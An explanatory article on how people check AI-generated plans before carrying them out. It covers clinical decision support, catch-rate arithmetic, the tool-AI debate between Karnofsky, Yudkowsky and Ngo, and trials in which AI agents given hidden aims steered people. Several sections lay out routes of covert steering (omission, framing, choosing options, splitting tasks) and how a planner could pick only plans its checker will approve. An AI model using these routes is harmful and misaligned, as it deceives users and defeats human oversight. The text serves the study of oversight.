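# Checking AI-generated plans that people will carry out

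## What does it mean for people to carry out an AI's plan?

Many AI systems recommend actions and leave people to carry them out. A clinic for patients with memory problems, for example, might use software that drafts a treatment plan, which may include medication, based on a patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences. A clinician would read the draft, change whatever looks wrong, approve it and treat the patient. Such software is ordinary. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers tools of this type and includes a treatment planner for cognitive impairment among its examples. Similar software suggests next steps to welfare caseworkers and targets to armies.

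Decision support is the general name for software that advises a person who keeps the formal power to decide. A plan is one or more actions recommended to serve a goal, with or without reasons given. Both the name of a single antibiotic and a year's schedule of drugs and tests count as plans.

### Who proposes, who checks, who acts

The clinic has three roles. The proposer is the AI that makes the plan, the checker is the person who approves it, and the executor is the person who carries it out. Often one clinician both checks and executes the plan, which makes the two roles easy to confuse.

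A Google system separates drafting a plan from approving it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an AI that interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or personal advice, a ban enforced by a second AI component that screens each reply. After the interview, the system writes up the case in the standard clinical format (the patient's account, the measurements, the assessment and the plan) and drafts a message to the patient. A physician can review the file at any later time, check it against the full transcript and edit it. The physician then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation, and the patient receives no advice before then. Across 60 scenarios, the final decisions were better with the AI than with nurse practitioners, physician assistants or early-career doctors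 working under the same ban, though Vedadi and colleagues add that their set-up probably understates what clinicians can do. The patients were also actors, so the study did not test how the plans would be carried out. In a real clinic, that would involve the patient, the pharmacist and whoever draws the blood.

Some tools reverse the order and check a person's work. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a tool in Nairobi double-checks the work of clinical officers. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes two Nigerian clinics where health workers drafted care plans and could revise them after feedback from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and answers in text. Most current advice tools run on an LLM. The three roles still fit, because the feedback is the plan and the health worker decides whether to act on it.

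Psychologists who study advice call a similar arrangement a judge–advisor system, in which the advisor supplies input and the judge alone decides. Whether an approver is really a judge depends on what the job involves. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes people whose task is to approve a decision that a computer has already made, and calls the result "a veneer of human oversight". It uses the term "decision support" only where the human always makes the substantive decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers the mere presence of a human unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because the person has too little control over the system.

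### The contrast with an AI agent

An AI agent carries out its own plans. Lassiter and Bent found in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that the word "agent" has no settled definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent as software that contains one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there.

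Utah has been testing a system that can either act as an agent or only propose actions for a person to approve. A chatbot from the company Doctronic asks patients about their prescriptions and medical history and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy; otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor. There are 192 eligible drugs, for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). When the chatbot issues renewals itself, it is an agent. But in the first of the pilot's three phases, a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*,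 so the chatbot could only propose renewals.

The software can be equally capable in both arrangements. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. They sort agents by the user's role, from operator (the user drives and the agent helps on request) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who can only watch. Scales like this are old, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines.

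At the approver level, a person gives approval in certain risky situations, and then the agent acts. This level looks most like the clinic, but the resemblance can mislead because in the clinic a person carries out the plan. That person may notice on the day that the plan prescribes a drug the patient already takes.

The value of an approval also depends on what the approver has understood. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher John Schulman proposed that AI systems ask permission before any consequential action (Schulman 2023, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*). The person would have to understand the action's rationale, drawbacks and benefits, rather than just press "Okay", and the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman called the idea "deeply flawed in its own ways" and expected heavy pressure to drop it, because it would slow everything down.

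### One recommendation, many steps or a standing policy

The checker's work depends on the size of the plan. Another of the FDA's examples is a small plan, in which software recommends one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The checker makes one judgement about one patient and has most of the relevant facts.

The memory clinic's plan has many steps that depend on each other, such as starting a drug, testing after six weeks, and raising the dose if the test is clear. The clinician approves the dose increase before anyone knows the test result. A plan with more steps is also more likely to contain an error. If each step independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a ten-step plan has an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong step (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and a reader who finds nine steps sensible has learned little about the tenth.

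A standing policy is a rule for everyone who fits a description. A hospital order set, for example, is a ready-made bundle of instructions for patients who enter critical care. If a hospital adopts an AI's order set for every admission, a single approval covers thousands of patients, and any mistake in the set reaches all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common terms for the person's role in overseeing the AI. Someone in the loop approves each decision, someone on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and someone over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. A checker in the loop suits a single recommendation, but a policy tends to move the checker over the loop, where the evidence is totals that can look good while a small group of patients does badly.

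### Three ways to go wrong

An AI's plan can be mistaken even when its aim is right. Suppose a patient's record leaves out a slow heartbeat, and the AI recommends donepezil, a common dementia drug that can slow the heart further. A checker can catch the error by taking the patient's pulse.

The plan can also serve another aim. Suppose two drugs work equally well, and the software recommends the more expensive one because the software's vendor earns a commission on it. Every medical statement in the plan may be true, so a checker who looks only for medical errors will pass it. This is hidden steering, meaning advice that moves people towards an aim they have not been told about and would not endorse.

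Adherence is how far people do what an approved plan recommends. The clinician may prescribe half the recommended dose, and the patient may stop taking the tablets after a week of nausea. Low adherence makes a good plan less effective, but it can protect a patient from a bad one, so it is not a fault in itself. It also makes results hard to interpret, since a patient who gets worse may have had a bad plan or one that nobody followed.

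Mistakes and hidden steering both get through more easily when the checker trusts the machine too much. This tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny is called automation bias, and the FDA distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as when the clinician prescribes donepezil to the patient with the slow heart rate. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no prompt appeared, as when the clinician never orders a thyroid test because the software did not mention one, even though an underactive thyroid can cause memory trouble. The FDA adds that urgency makes the bias worse because it leaves no time to weigh other information.

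### The arithmetic of checking

How much a checker helps is partly a matter of counting. Call a plan bad if it is mistaken or serves another aim, and let *b* be the share of bad plans among those that the AI proposes. The catch rate *d* is the share of bad plans that the checker rejects or repairs. The false rejection rate *f* is the share of good plans that the checker rejects. The bad share among approved plans is then

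b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The top line counts the bad plans that slip through. The bottom line adds the good plans that the checker lets pass.

Take 1,000 plans, of which 10% are bad, and a checker with a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 20%. Of the 100 bad plans, 40 get through. Of the 900 good ones, 720 do. That leaves 40 bad plans among 760 approved, or about 5.3%. The checker has roughly halved the danger in any one approved plan, at the price of 180 good plans. (The formula treats a caught plan as gone. If the clinician instead mends all 60 and carries them out, the share is 40 in 820, or 4.9%.)

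If the catch rate equals the false rejection rate, the factors (1 − d) and (1 − f) cancel and the bad share is 10% again, so the plans that go ahead are no safer, however strict the checker is. For example, someone who rejected 60% of plans at random would approve 40 bad ones and 360 good ones. Fewer patients would be harmed by bad plans, but only because fewer would get a plan. The clinic could do as well by using the software only two days in five.

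| Checker | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Bad plans approved | Good plans approved | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The worked example | 60% | 20% | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Equally discerning, quicker to reject | 80% | 40% | 20 | 540 | 3.6% |
| Rejects 60% at random | 60% | 60% | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| Rejects good plans more often than bad | 20% | 40% | 80 | 540 | 12.9% |

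The "equally discerning" row is based on a distinction from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to human oversight. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from sound outputs, and response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given the same evidence. In the standard model, sensitivity equals z(d) − z(f), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It is 1.09 for both the checker in the worked example and the quicker one, and zero for anyone who rejects at random. Telling staff to be stricter moves them from the second row of the table to the third, so fewer bad plans pass and twice as many good ones fail. To reduce both kinds of error at once, staff need better information, more time or more skill.

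The rate at which checkers say no is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of how well they check. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends qualitative review of cases as well. A low rate is just as ambiguous. In the first five months of the Utah pilot, physicians at Doctronic agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which cautions that the sample was small. The other 9% could have been rejected by checkers who turned down exactly the bad recommendations or by checkers who turned down 9% at random.

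Telling those possibilities apart requires an independent verdict on each plan. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) used a physician panel's verdicts on 1,469 Kenyan clinic records. They counted 115 harmful recommendations and found 67 of them still in the final notes, which implies a catch rate of about 42%.

The catch rate also depends on the errors being checked, not just on the checker. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, gave 801 people pairs of faces that commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. The reviewers removed some of the false matches. They did worse when the software ran at stricter security settings, presumably because the false matches that survive a strict setting are the closest lookalikes. Their success also varied with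 the algorithm. If the same is true of plans, a better proposer will leave its checkers with errors that are harder to catch. Suppose an upgrade halves the bad share in the worked example, from 10% to 5%, but the catch rate falls from 60% to 30% because the remaining mistakes are subtler. The bad share among approved plans then drops from 5.3% to 4.4%, instead of the 2.6% it would have reached with the old catch rate.

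## Is an AI safe if it only proposes plans and people act on them?

Doctronic's chatbot in Utah can renew a prescription itself or wait for a practitioner to authorise the renewal, and waiting looks safer. Some researchers have hoped that AI far more capable than any person would also be safer if people had to approve or carry out its actions. A very capable agent with the wrong goal could do great harm before anyone stopped it, whereas an AI that can only display text leaves every action to its readers.

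### Tool AI and oracles

The best-known version of this hope comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take, adjust or ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool displays it with its likely effects and the alternatives. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the display to deceive anyone.

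An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky thought his tool was safer than the oracles others had discussed, which were agents locked in a box or agents with the goal of answering helpfully. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that an oracle with such a goal might give answers that manipulate users into asking easy questions, and that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer. People could also misuse an oracle that was itself safe.

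Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the charity (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to program. Karnofsky had sketched a loop that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome by what the user wants and reports the best action. Yudkowsky replied that no general planner can try every action, so its output also depends on which plans its search method finds easily. A planner that beats people must also be capable of original research. Computer scientists took about thirty years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position.

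Explaining a plan to the user is also hard. A chess computer's true reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, too many for a person to follow. Designers might therefore require plans that the user can understand, but then the user's state of mind becomes part of what the program optimises. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks a program that only displays text for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The answer scores perfectly because the disease is gone at no cost.

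The two men also disagreed about whether people would keep to tools. Karnofsky expected tools to be the default because most software already worked that way. Yudkowsky countered that most software acts without waiting for approval. For example, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders within microseconds. Commenters on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the argument, added that anyone who has a tool can easily turn it into an agent. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 retrospective, summarizes Branwen's argument that agents will also be more intelligent and worth more money. One commenter on that post thought both camps "fairly wrong", since AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". That had changed by February 2025, when *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic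 Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the leading companies as increasingly focused on building generalist agents. This history suggests that a tool will stay a tool only if somebody enforces the restriction, though it doesn't show that tools are unsafe.

### Yudkowsky's case, premise by premise

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated the AI researcher Richard Ngo by text chat, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. Ngo asked about a planner that never carries out its plans and only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky's answer, together with a list of dangers that he published in 2022, amounts to this argument:

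1. The plans that matter most achieve something so hard that people could not have devised them.
2. Such plans come only from a powerful search over possible outcomes.
3. A search that powerful will, by default, also be able to find ways of manipulating people.
4. People who carry out a plan are a means of execution, much as a robot would be.
5. People cannot check such a plan well enough to tell a good one from a disastrous one.

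If all five hold, routing the plan through people gives little protection.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from an extreme task, which is stopping other developers from building an AI capable of destroying the world. He expects several to be able to build one soon after the first developer can, so the first must use its AI for something big enough to stop them. His stand-in example, which he does not recommend, is using nanomachines to melt the world's graphics processors, the chips AI runs on. He agrees that weak planners are safe but thinks they are useless for this purpose. He joked that he could write a perfectly safe planner, a one-line program that tells Ngo to save the world. A good specialist could have written the memory clinic's treatment plan, so his argument is no reason to fear the clinic's software.

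"Search" here means any process that picks, from many possible actions, those whose consequences score highly on some measure. Soares explained why plans for hard tasks need search. A plan that succeeds in a messy world has to cope with obstacles, and its steps must not undo each other, as they would if one step traded five oranges for two apples and the next traded those apples for four oranges. He imagined a start-up plan that succeeds almost every time. It would need an answer to every competitor, perhaps including superhumanly good analysis of their psychological weak points, and would be alarming wherever it came from.

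Yudkowsky thinks that designing nanomachines and outwitting people require overlapping skills, just as a system trained to drive red cars well also learns nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. He doesn't rule out a narrower planner, but he expects the first methods that work to produce a general one.

He saw no obvious difference between an AI that sends a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory and one whose sequence a person reads and retypes into an email. To illustrate the difficulty of checking a plan, he imagined giving thirteenth-century engineers a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they do not know. He added that if people could foresee all the effects of a plan, the AI would be no better than they are in that field. This argument assumes that checking a plan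 is nearly as hard as making it, which others dispute. The first serious failure might also kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

Some of these premises are close to true by definition. People who carry out a plan are a means of carrying it out, and Soares thought the link between a plan working and being well aimed was almost a tautology. The others are empirical claims about how hard the necessary tasks are, whether training in one skill also produces the other, and how many bad plans people catch. Yudkowsky supported these with analogies, mostly from evolution, not experiments. He admitted in the debate that AI had already surprised him once by becoming much more capable without rewriting its own code.

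### Wentworth and the list of plans

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on an agent choosing or carrying out a plan. In a conversation that the other participant later paraphrased in writing, he imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Many of the plans near the top begin by acquiring power and resources, because those help with almost any goal. Most ways of acquiring them would hurt people, since human values are complicated and a plan can work without respecting any of them. An honest oracle that only read out the list would therefore be dangerous. Wentworth thinks it would be far too optimistic to expect half of the plans to be reasonable if someone asked it for 100.

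Even a very good checker can approve mostly bad plans if good plans are rare enough. Suppose that one proposed plan in a million is good, and that a checker rejects 99.9% of the bad plans and only 20% of the good ones. For every million plans, it approves about 1,000 bad ones and an average of 0.8 good ones, or about 1,250 bad plans for every good one.

The calculation assumes that the AI proposes good plans only as often as they occur in the list, but training can change that. One critic of Wentworth's argument observed that the gap between one good plan in a hundred and one in ten billion is smaller than it looks, because finding the good plan takes about 7 halvings of the field for the first and about 33 for the second. Any method of telling good plans from bad can guide that search. The reply was that the method may be too slow. If a person needs ten hours to judge a plan and one in 100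 million is good, finding the first good plan would take more than 100,000 years of reading. But people do not have to wait for a perfect plan, because the system can learn from their judgments about which of two flawed plans is better.

Ngo objected that the argument looks the same whatever the task. If "cure cancer" is replaced with "beat a chess grandmaster", the argument seems to prove that chess programs are dangerous, which they are not. He proposed a scale that runs from chess through a Shakespeare-level poem, the Riemann hypothesis, a billion-dollar company and a cure for cancer to taking over the galaxy. He was willing to concede the argument for the galaxy, but asked where on the scale it begins to hold, and why. One answer was that danger grows with the task's difficulty and how entangled it is with the outside world, since a chess program searches only board positions. That answer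 doesn't identify the point at which the argument begins to hold. Ngo guessed that it still fails at the Riemann hypothesis, and Yudkowsky had himself said that a superhuman theorem-prover might be possible without the dangerous kind of agency.

A complete plan for a messier task, such as curing cancer, would have to state what to do after every experiment. If each experiment has two possible results, thirty in a row produce more than a billion branches (2³⁰), too many for anyone to write out. A usable plan will therefore require people at some point to build or consult something that decides what to do as results arrive. Anyone who approves the plan is also approving decisions that haven't been made yet.

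### Can a planner search without wanting anything?

Ngo accepted that good plans require reasoning about consequences but denied that the reasoner must want those consequences. He described a system that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. It works out what the plan's steps would cause, but it does not choose its words for their effect on the reader. Ngo also thought that people seek power largely because evolution rewarded it. An AI trained differently might become far better than people at science while remaining poor at taking control.

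His distinction becomes clearer if one asks what the planner maximises. Let *p* be a plan, *V* a measure of how well things turn out, and E[*V*] the average value to expect. A planner might rank plans by any of these:

- E[*V* | people carry out *p*], which favours plans that would work if followed
- E[*V* | the program displays *p*], which favours texts that lead to high *V* once somebody has read them, whatever they recommend
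- P(readers approve *p*), which favours texts that people accept

A planner that ranks plans by how well they would work if followed does not select them for their effect on readers. If its best plan begins with manipulating the operator, that step will be written plainly in the plan, and the operator can stop reading. If the planner instead ranks plans by what happens once they are displayed, a plan can rank higher because its text covertly steers the reader. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that Karnofsky's sketch did not specify which ranking to use. Its prediction step could mean predicting either what happens if people implement an action or what happens if the computation outputs it.

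The share of bad plans a checker catches depends on how the planner chooses which plans to display. Suppose a checker misses one bad plan in 1,000. If the planner chooses without considering whether the checker will approve, the checker should catch about 99.9% of the bad plans displayed. But if the planner searches 10,000 bad plans for ones the checker will approve, it will find about ten. If it displays only those, the checker will catch none of them, despite being just as careful.

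Yudkowsky granted that Ngo's hypothetical planner makes sense and might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He was unsure that training would produce one. He also pointed out that an operator can enter the real world as the hypothetical situation, and a single line of code would then turn the planner into an agent. Karnofsky had found it reassuring that this last step is easy to swap.

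Training poses a dilemma even for people who want only a planner. If they reward plans that sound effective, they will get effective plans that nobody should follow, but rewarding plans that look acceptable pushes the system towards ranking plans by how likely people are to approve them. Ngo wondered whether training could lead a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky thought that 1% would be lethal if the AI could design nanomachines. Neither offered a measurement, but experiments can test how much a system shapes its advice to sway readers.

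### The veto and the delay

A person's power to refuse a plan has some value however the planner works internally. *Tools versus agents* (2012) gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, one to kill all humans and one to cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan if it scored higher, whereas a tool would list both and people would easily choose the second. Many real mistakes are nearly as obvious to someone with the right knowledge, such as recommending a dementia drug for a patient with a slow heartbeat.

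It also helps that people act slowly. They take days or months over what a machine might do in seconds, and they can carry out one step, check the result and stop if it looks wrong. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail without such feedback. He suggested giving a tool more freedom gradually, one field at a time, as people found that particular steps no longer needed review. Utah's prescription pilot started with a similar approach.

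A large plan also needs many people, any of whom might notice that something is wrong. If 50 people each have an independent 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Yudkowsky's scenarios are designed to defeat this safeguard. In one, an AI pays somebody to mix proteins that arrived by post, without that person knowing what they are for or that an AI is involved. Fifty people who each see only a harmless fragment do not have 50 independent chances of noticing. Delay also helps little if the harm appears only at the last step, and competitors who skip the review will be faster.

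Yudkowsky wrote in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that he had tried to state precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions and had not got far. Part of the answer is how often people catch the bad plans that a particular system actually proposes and how often they wrongly reject its good ones, and both rates can be measured.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI with no aims to begin with. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Ideally it would compute

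P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and one gives a drug a 90% chance of being safe while the other gives it 10%. The system should then answer 50%, which warns the reader that the evidence is divided. A system that backed a single theory would sound confident and might be badly wrong.

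Several features are meant to keep the system from having aims. The training objective does not depend on interactions with the real world, so it does not reward the system for giving answers that change the world. Users can also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. This guards against self-fulfilling forecasts, such as an election prediction that sways voters. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because the training problem has a single correct solution and more computing brings the system closer to it.

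They propose three uses: helping scientists, helping researchers build more advanced AI safely, and acting as a guardrail on AI agents. The guardrail estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. In this use, an AI checks the actions, and people decide how much risk to accept.

The obvious objection is that a good predictor provides most of what a planner needs. Anyone can write a program that uses it to estimate how likely each of a million actions is to reach some goal, then selects the most likely one. Wentworth's worry then applies to the selected action, even if every prediction was honest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a formal safety argument from Bengio's organisation LawZero and several universities, concedes much of this. Its guarantees cover misalignment and agency that arise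 within the predictor, but they do not stop anyone from making the predictor part of an agent.

In 2021, Yudkowsky considered something similar, an AI that does science only on observations it had no part in causing. He thought it might be less dangerous than an AI that does active science, but he could not see how it would achieve anything big enough to matter. Active science involves choosing experiments, which he counts as planning because the scientist searches for a set-up whose results will distinguish between rival theories. Bengio and colleagues reply that probabilistic predictions are enough to design experiments, without an agent trained by trial and error. Even without such an agent, something would still have to search through the possible experiments.

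The imagined world without the AI has a drawback for planning. A plan is useful because people read it and act on it, and in that world they never do. This hardly matters for a forecast of how a drug affects the heart, but it could matter a great deal for a plan to calm a bank run, because its success depends on how people react to the announcement.

A proof about the ideal calculation cannot show whether a real neural network would come close enough to it, so that has to be tested empirically. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, in which an agent might propose a software patch and Scientist AI would predict the consequences. The paper still calls for independent verification and operational controls around the predictor.

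## How can a plan steer people without their noticing?

A proposer can secretly steer people using only true statements, by choosing which ones to include and how to arrange them. Someone could promote a drug this way to earn a commission.

### Five routes

The proposer decides which options to list. A family asks a travel app for a hotel and gets three suggestions, all from a chain that pays the app. They may compare the three carefully but not consider the cheaper guesthouse next door, because the app didn't list it.

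A plan can also steer people by leaving things out. For example, a shopping assistant might recommend a used car and correctly describe its engine, mileage and tyres, but not mention that an expensive repair is due next month. Omissions are harder to spot than falsehoods because the checker must already know what should be there.

The way a risk is framed can change a decision without changing any fact. Saying that nine in ten washing machines run for five years without a repair describes the same risk as saying that one in ten breaks down in that time, but an assistant set up to sell extended warranties will quote the second figure.

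Some plans begin with steps that close off later choices. A renovation plan might have the owner tear out the old kitchen in week one and collect quotes for the new one in week three. Each task is a normal part of renovating, but by the time the quotes arrive, the owner can no longer keep the old kitchen.

A plan can also divide the work so that nobody sees the whole plan. Suppose an assistant asks one sibling to have their mother's house valued, another to visit a care home and a third to collect her medical records. Each errand is harmless, but a few weeks later the three have nearly arranged her move without any of them having agreed that she should go.

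### Where the aim comes from

An operator, the company or group that runs the AI, may instruct the AI to serve the operator's commercial or political aim. This kind of steering should stop if the operator deletes the instruction, and an inspector who has access to the instructions can find it.

A plan can also steer people when nobody intends it to. Developers often train an AI by collecting people's ratings of its answers and making highly rated answers more likely. If the raters cannot tell a good plan from one that merely looks good, training makes both more likely. The steering may then come from the ratings rather than from the AI's instructions.

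Training might also leave a system with an aim it pursues even when doing so earns no approval. For example, a study planner that was once rewarded whenever pupils came back might keep recommending plans that make pupils dependent on it, long after the developer stopped rewarding return visits. An inspector would find no trace of this aim in the instructions or the current ratings. There is much less evidence for this source of slanted plans than for the other two, partly because a slanted plan looks the same to its reader whatever caused it.

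### A trial with agents told to steer

An operator's aim is the easiest source of steering to reproduce in an experiment, because researchers can write it into the agent's instructions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents built on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. The neutral agent was instructed to help the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden aim of scoring points, with 100 for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. The third agent had the same aim plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three received the participant's personality scores.

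Each participant worked through three scenarios, either about purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop) or about emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work). Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget and one with a low initial price but ongoing fees. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options, talked with the agent for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

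| Outcome | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a harmful option, purchases | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Shifted to the best option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Shifted to the best option, emotional problems | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the agent helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
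| Found the agent helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The figures for harmful shifts in purchases come from the abstract. The results section gives 28.3% for the neutral agent and 61.4% for the simpler manipulative one, but the gap is large in both sets of figures. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a later version of the study in which the odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold. Odds grow faster than percentages, so a rise from 12.8% to 42.3% multiplies the share by 3.3 but the odds by five.

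The list of tactics added almost nothing to the harm, although more than twice as many people became suspicious about purchases. The figures for suspicion are probably too low, because the researchers counted only participants who brought up hidden motives without being asked.

The trial measured how well people resist an agent with a hidden aim, but did not estimate how often real assistants have one. Sabour and colleagues worry that agents nobody designed to manipulate could have similar effects, but even their simpler agent scored points for doing harm. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody spent money or took a medicine. The products had no brands, and the participants were not professionals checking plans in their own field. People who used the neutral agent also often moved to harmful options, so the effect of the hidden aim is the difference between the groups, about 27 percentage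 points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems.

### Steering in a bookshop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a choice closer to a real purchase. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, believing they would receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so a reader who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

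| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists them first and describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

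Detection accuracy is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero. The scores were low mostly because few readers suspected bias. Only 22.3% noticed any in the openly persuasive chatbot, but those who did usually named the right books.

Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, but the chatbot's words nearly tripled their share. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. Lavish praise for the sponsored books was so common that it could not explain why some readers chose them and others didn't. These are correlations, because each model chose its own tactics during the conversation. They still suggest that a checker should read a plan's descriptions of the rejected options at least as closely as its case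 for the recommended one.

These readers do not seem to have been much worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in each of the persuasion groups, so most who had kept the book still kept it, even knowing that a sponsor had influenced their choice. But sponsorship was random, so a sponsored novel was as likely to be good as any other, whereas a patient steered to the wrong drug could lose far more.

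The warning and labels roughly doubled detection but had no significant effect on what readers chose. A general warning worked better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), where some participants read it before an LLM tried to change their views. People may find it easier to defend an opinion they already hold than to judge a book they have never heard of.

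### Weaker effects and a null result

Results also vary with the subject. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers gave two versions of the model a hidden goal, and told one to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side, so the study compared the model with slanted text rather than with no persuasion.

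In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% from the other version. But the two versions often changed beliefs and behaviour about equally, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Counting manipulative phrases in a plan is therefore a poor way to estimate how much it will sway readers.

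The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. On one health measure, the version told not to deceive did worse than the cards. The health results are only mildly reassuring for medicine, because the health cards resembled customer reviews and were unusually persuasive. The model's safety training may also have made it less persuasive.

All these effects come from a single session. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a much longer field experiment, which randomised 3,160 users of an AI assistant. In the stealth group, the assistant was set to argue one side on universal basic income, and this had little effect. Laboratory conversations are about the topic the AI is pushing, whereas people who use an assistant every day mostly talk about other things. Plans are closer to the bookshop in this respect, since their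 readers have asked for a recommendation and are about to act on it.

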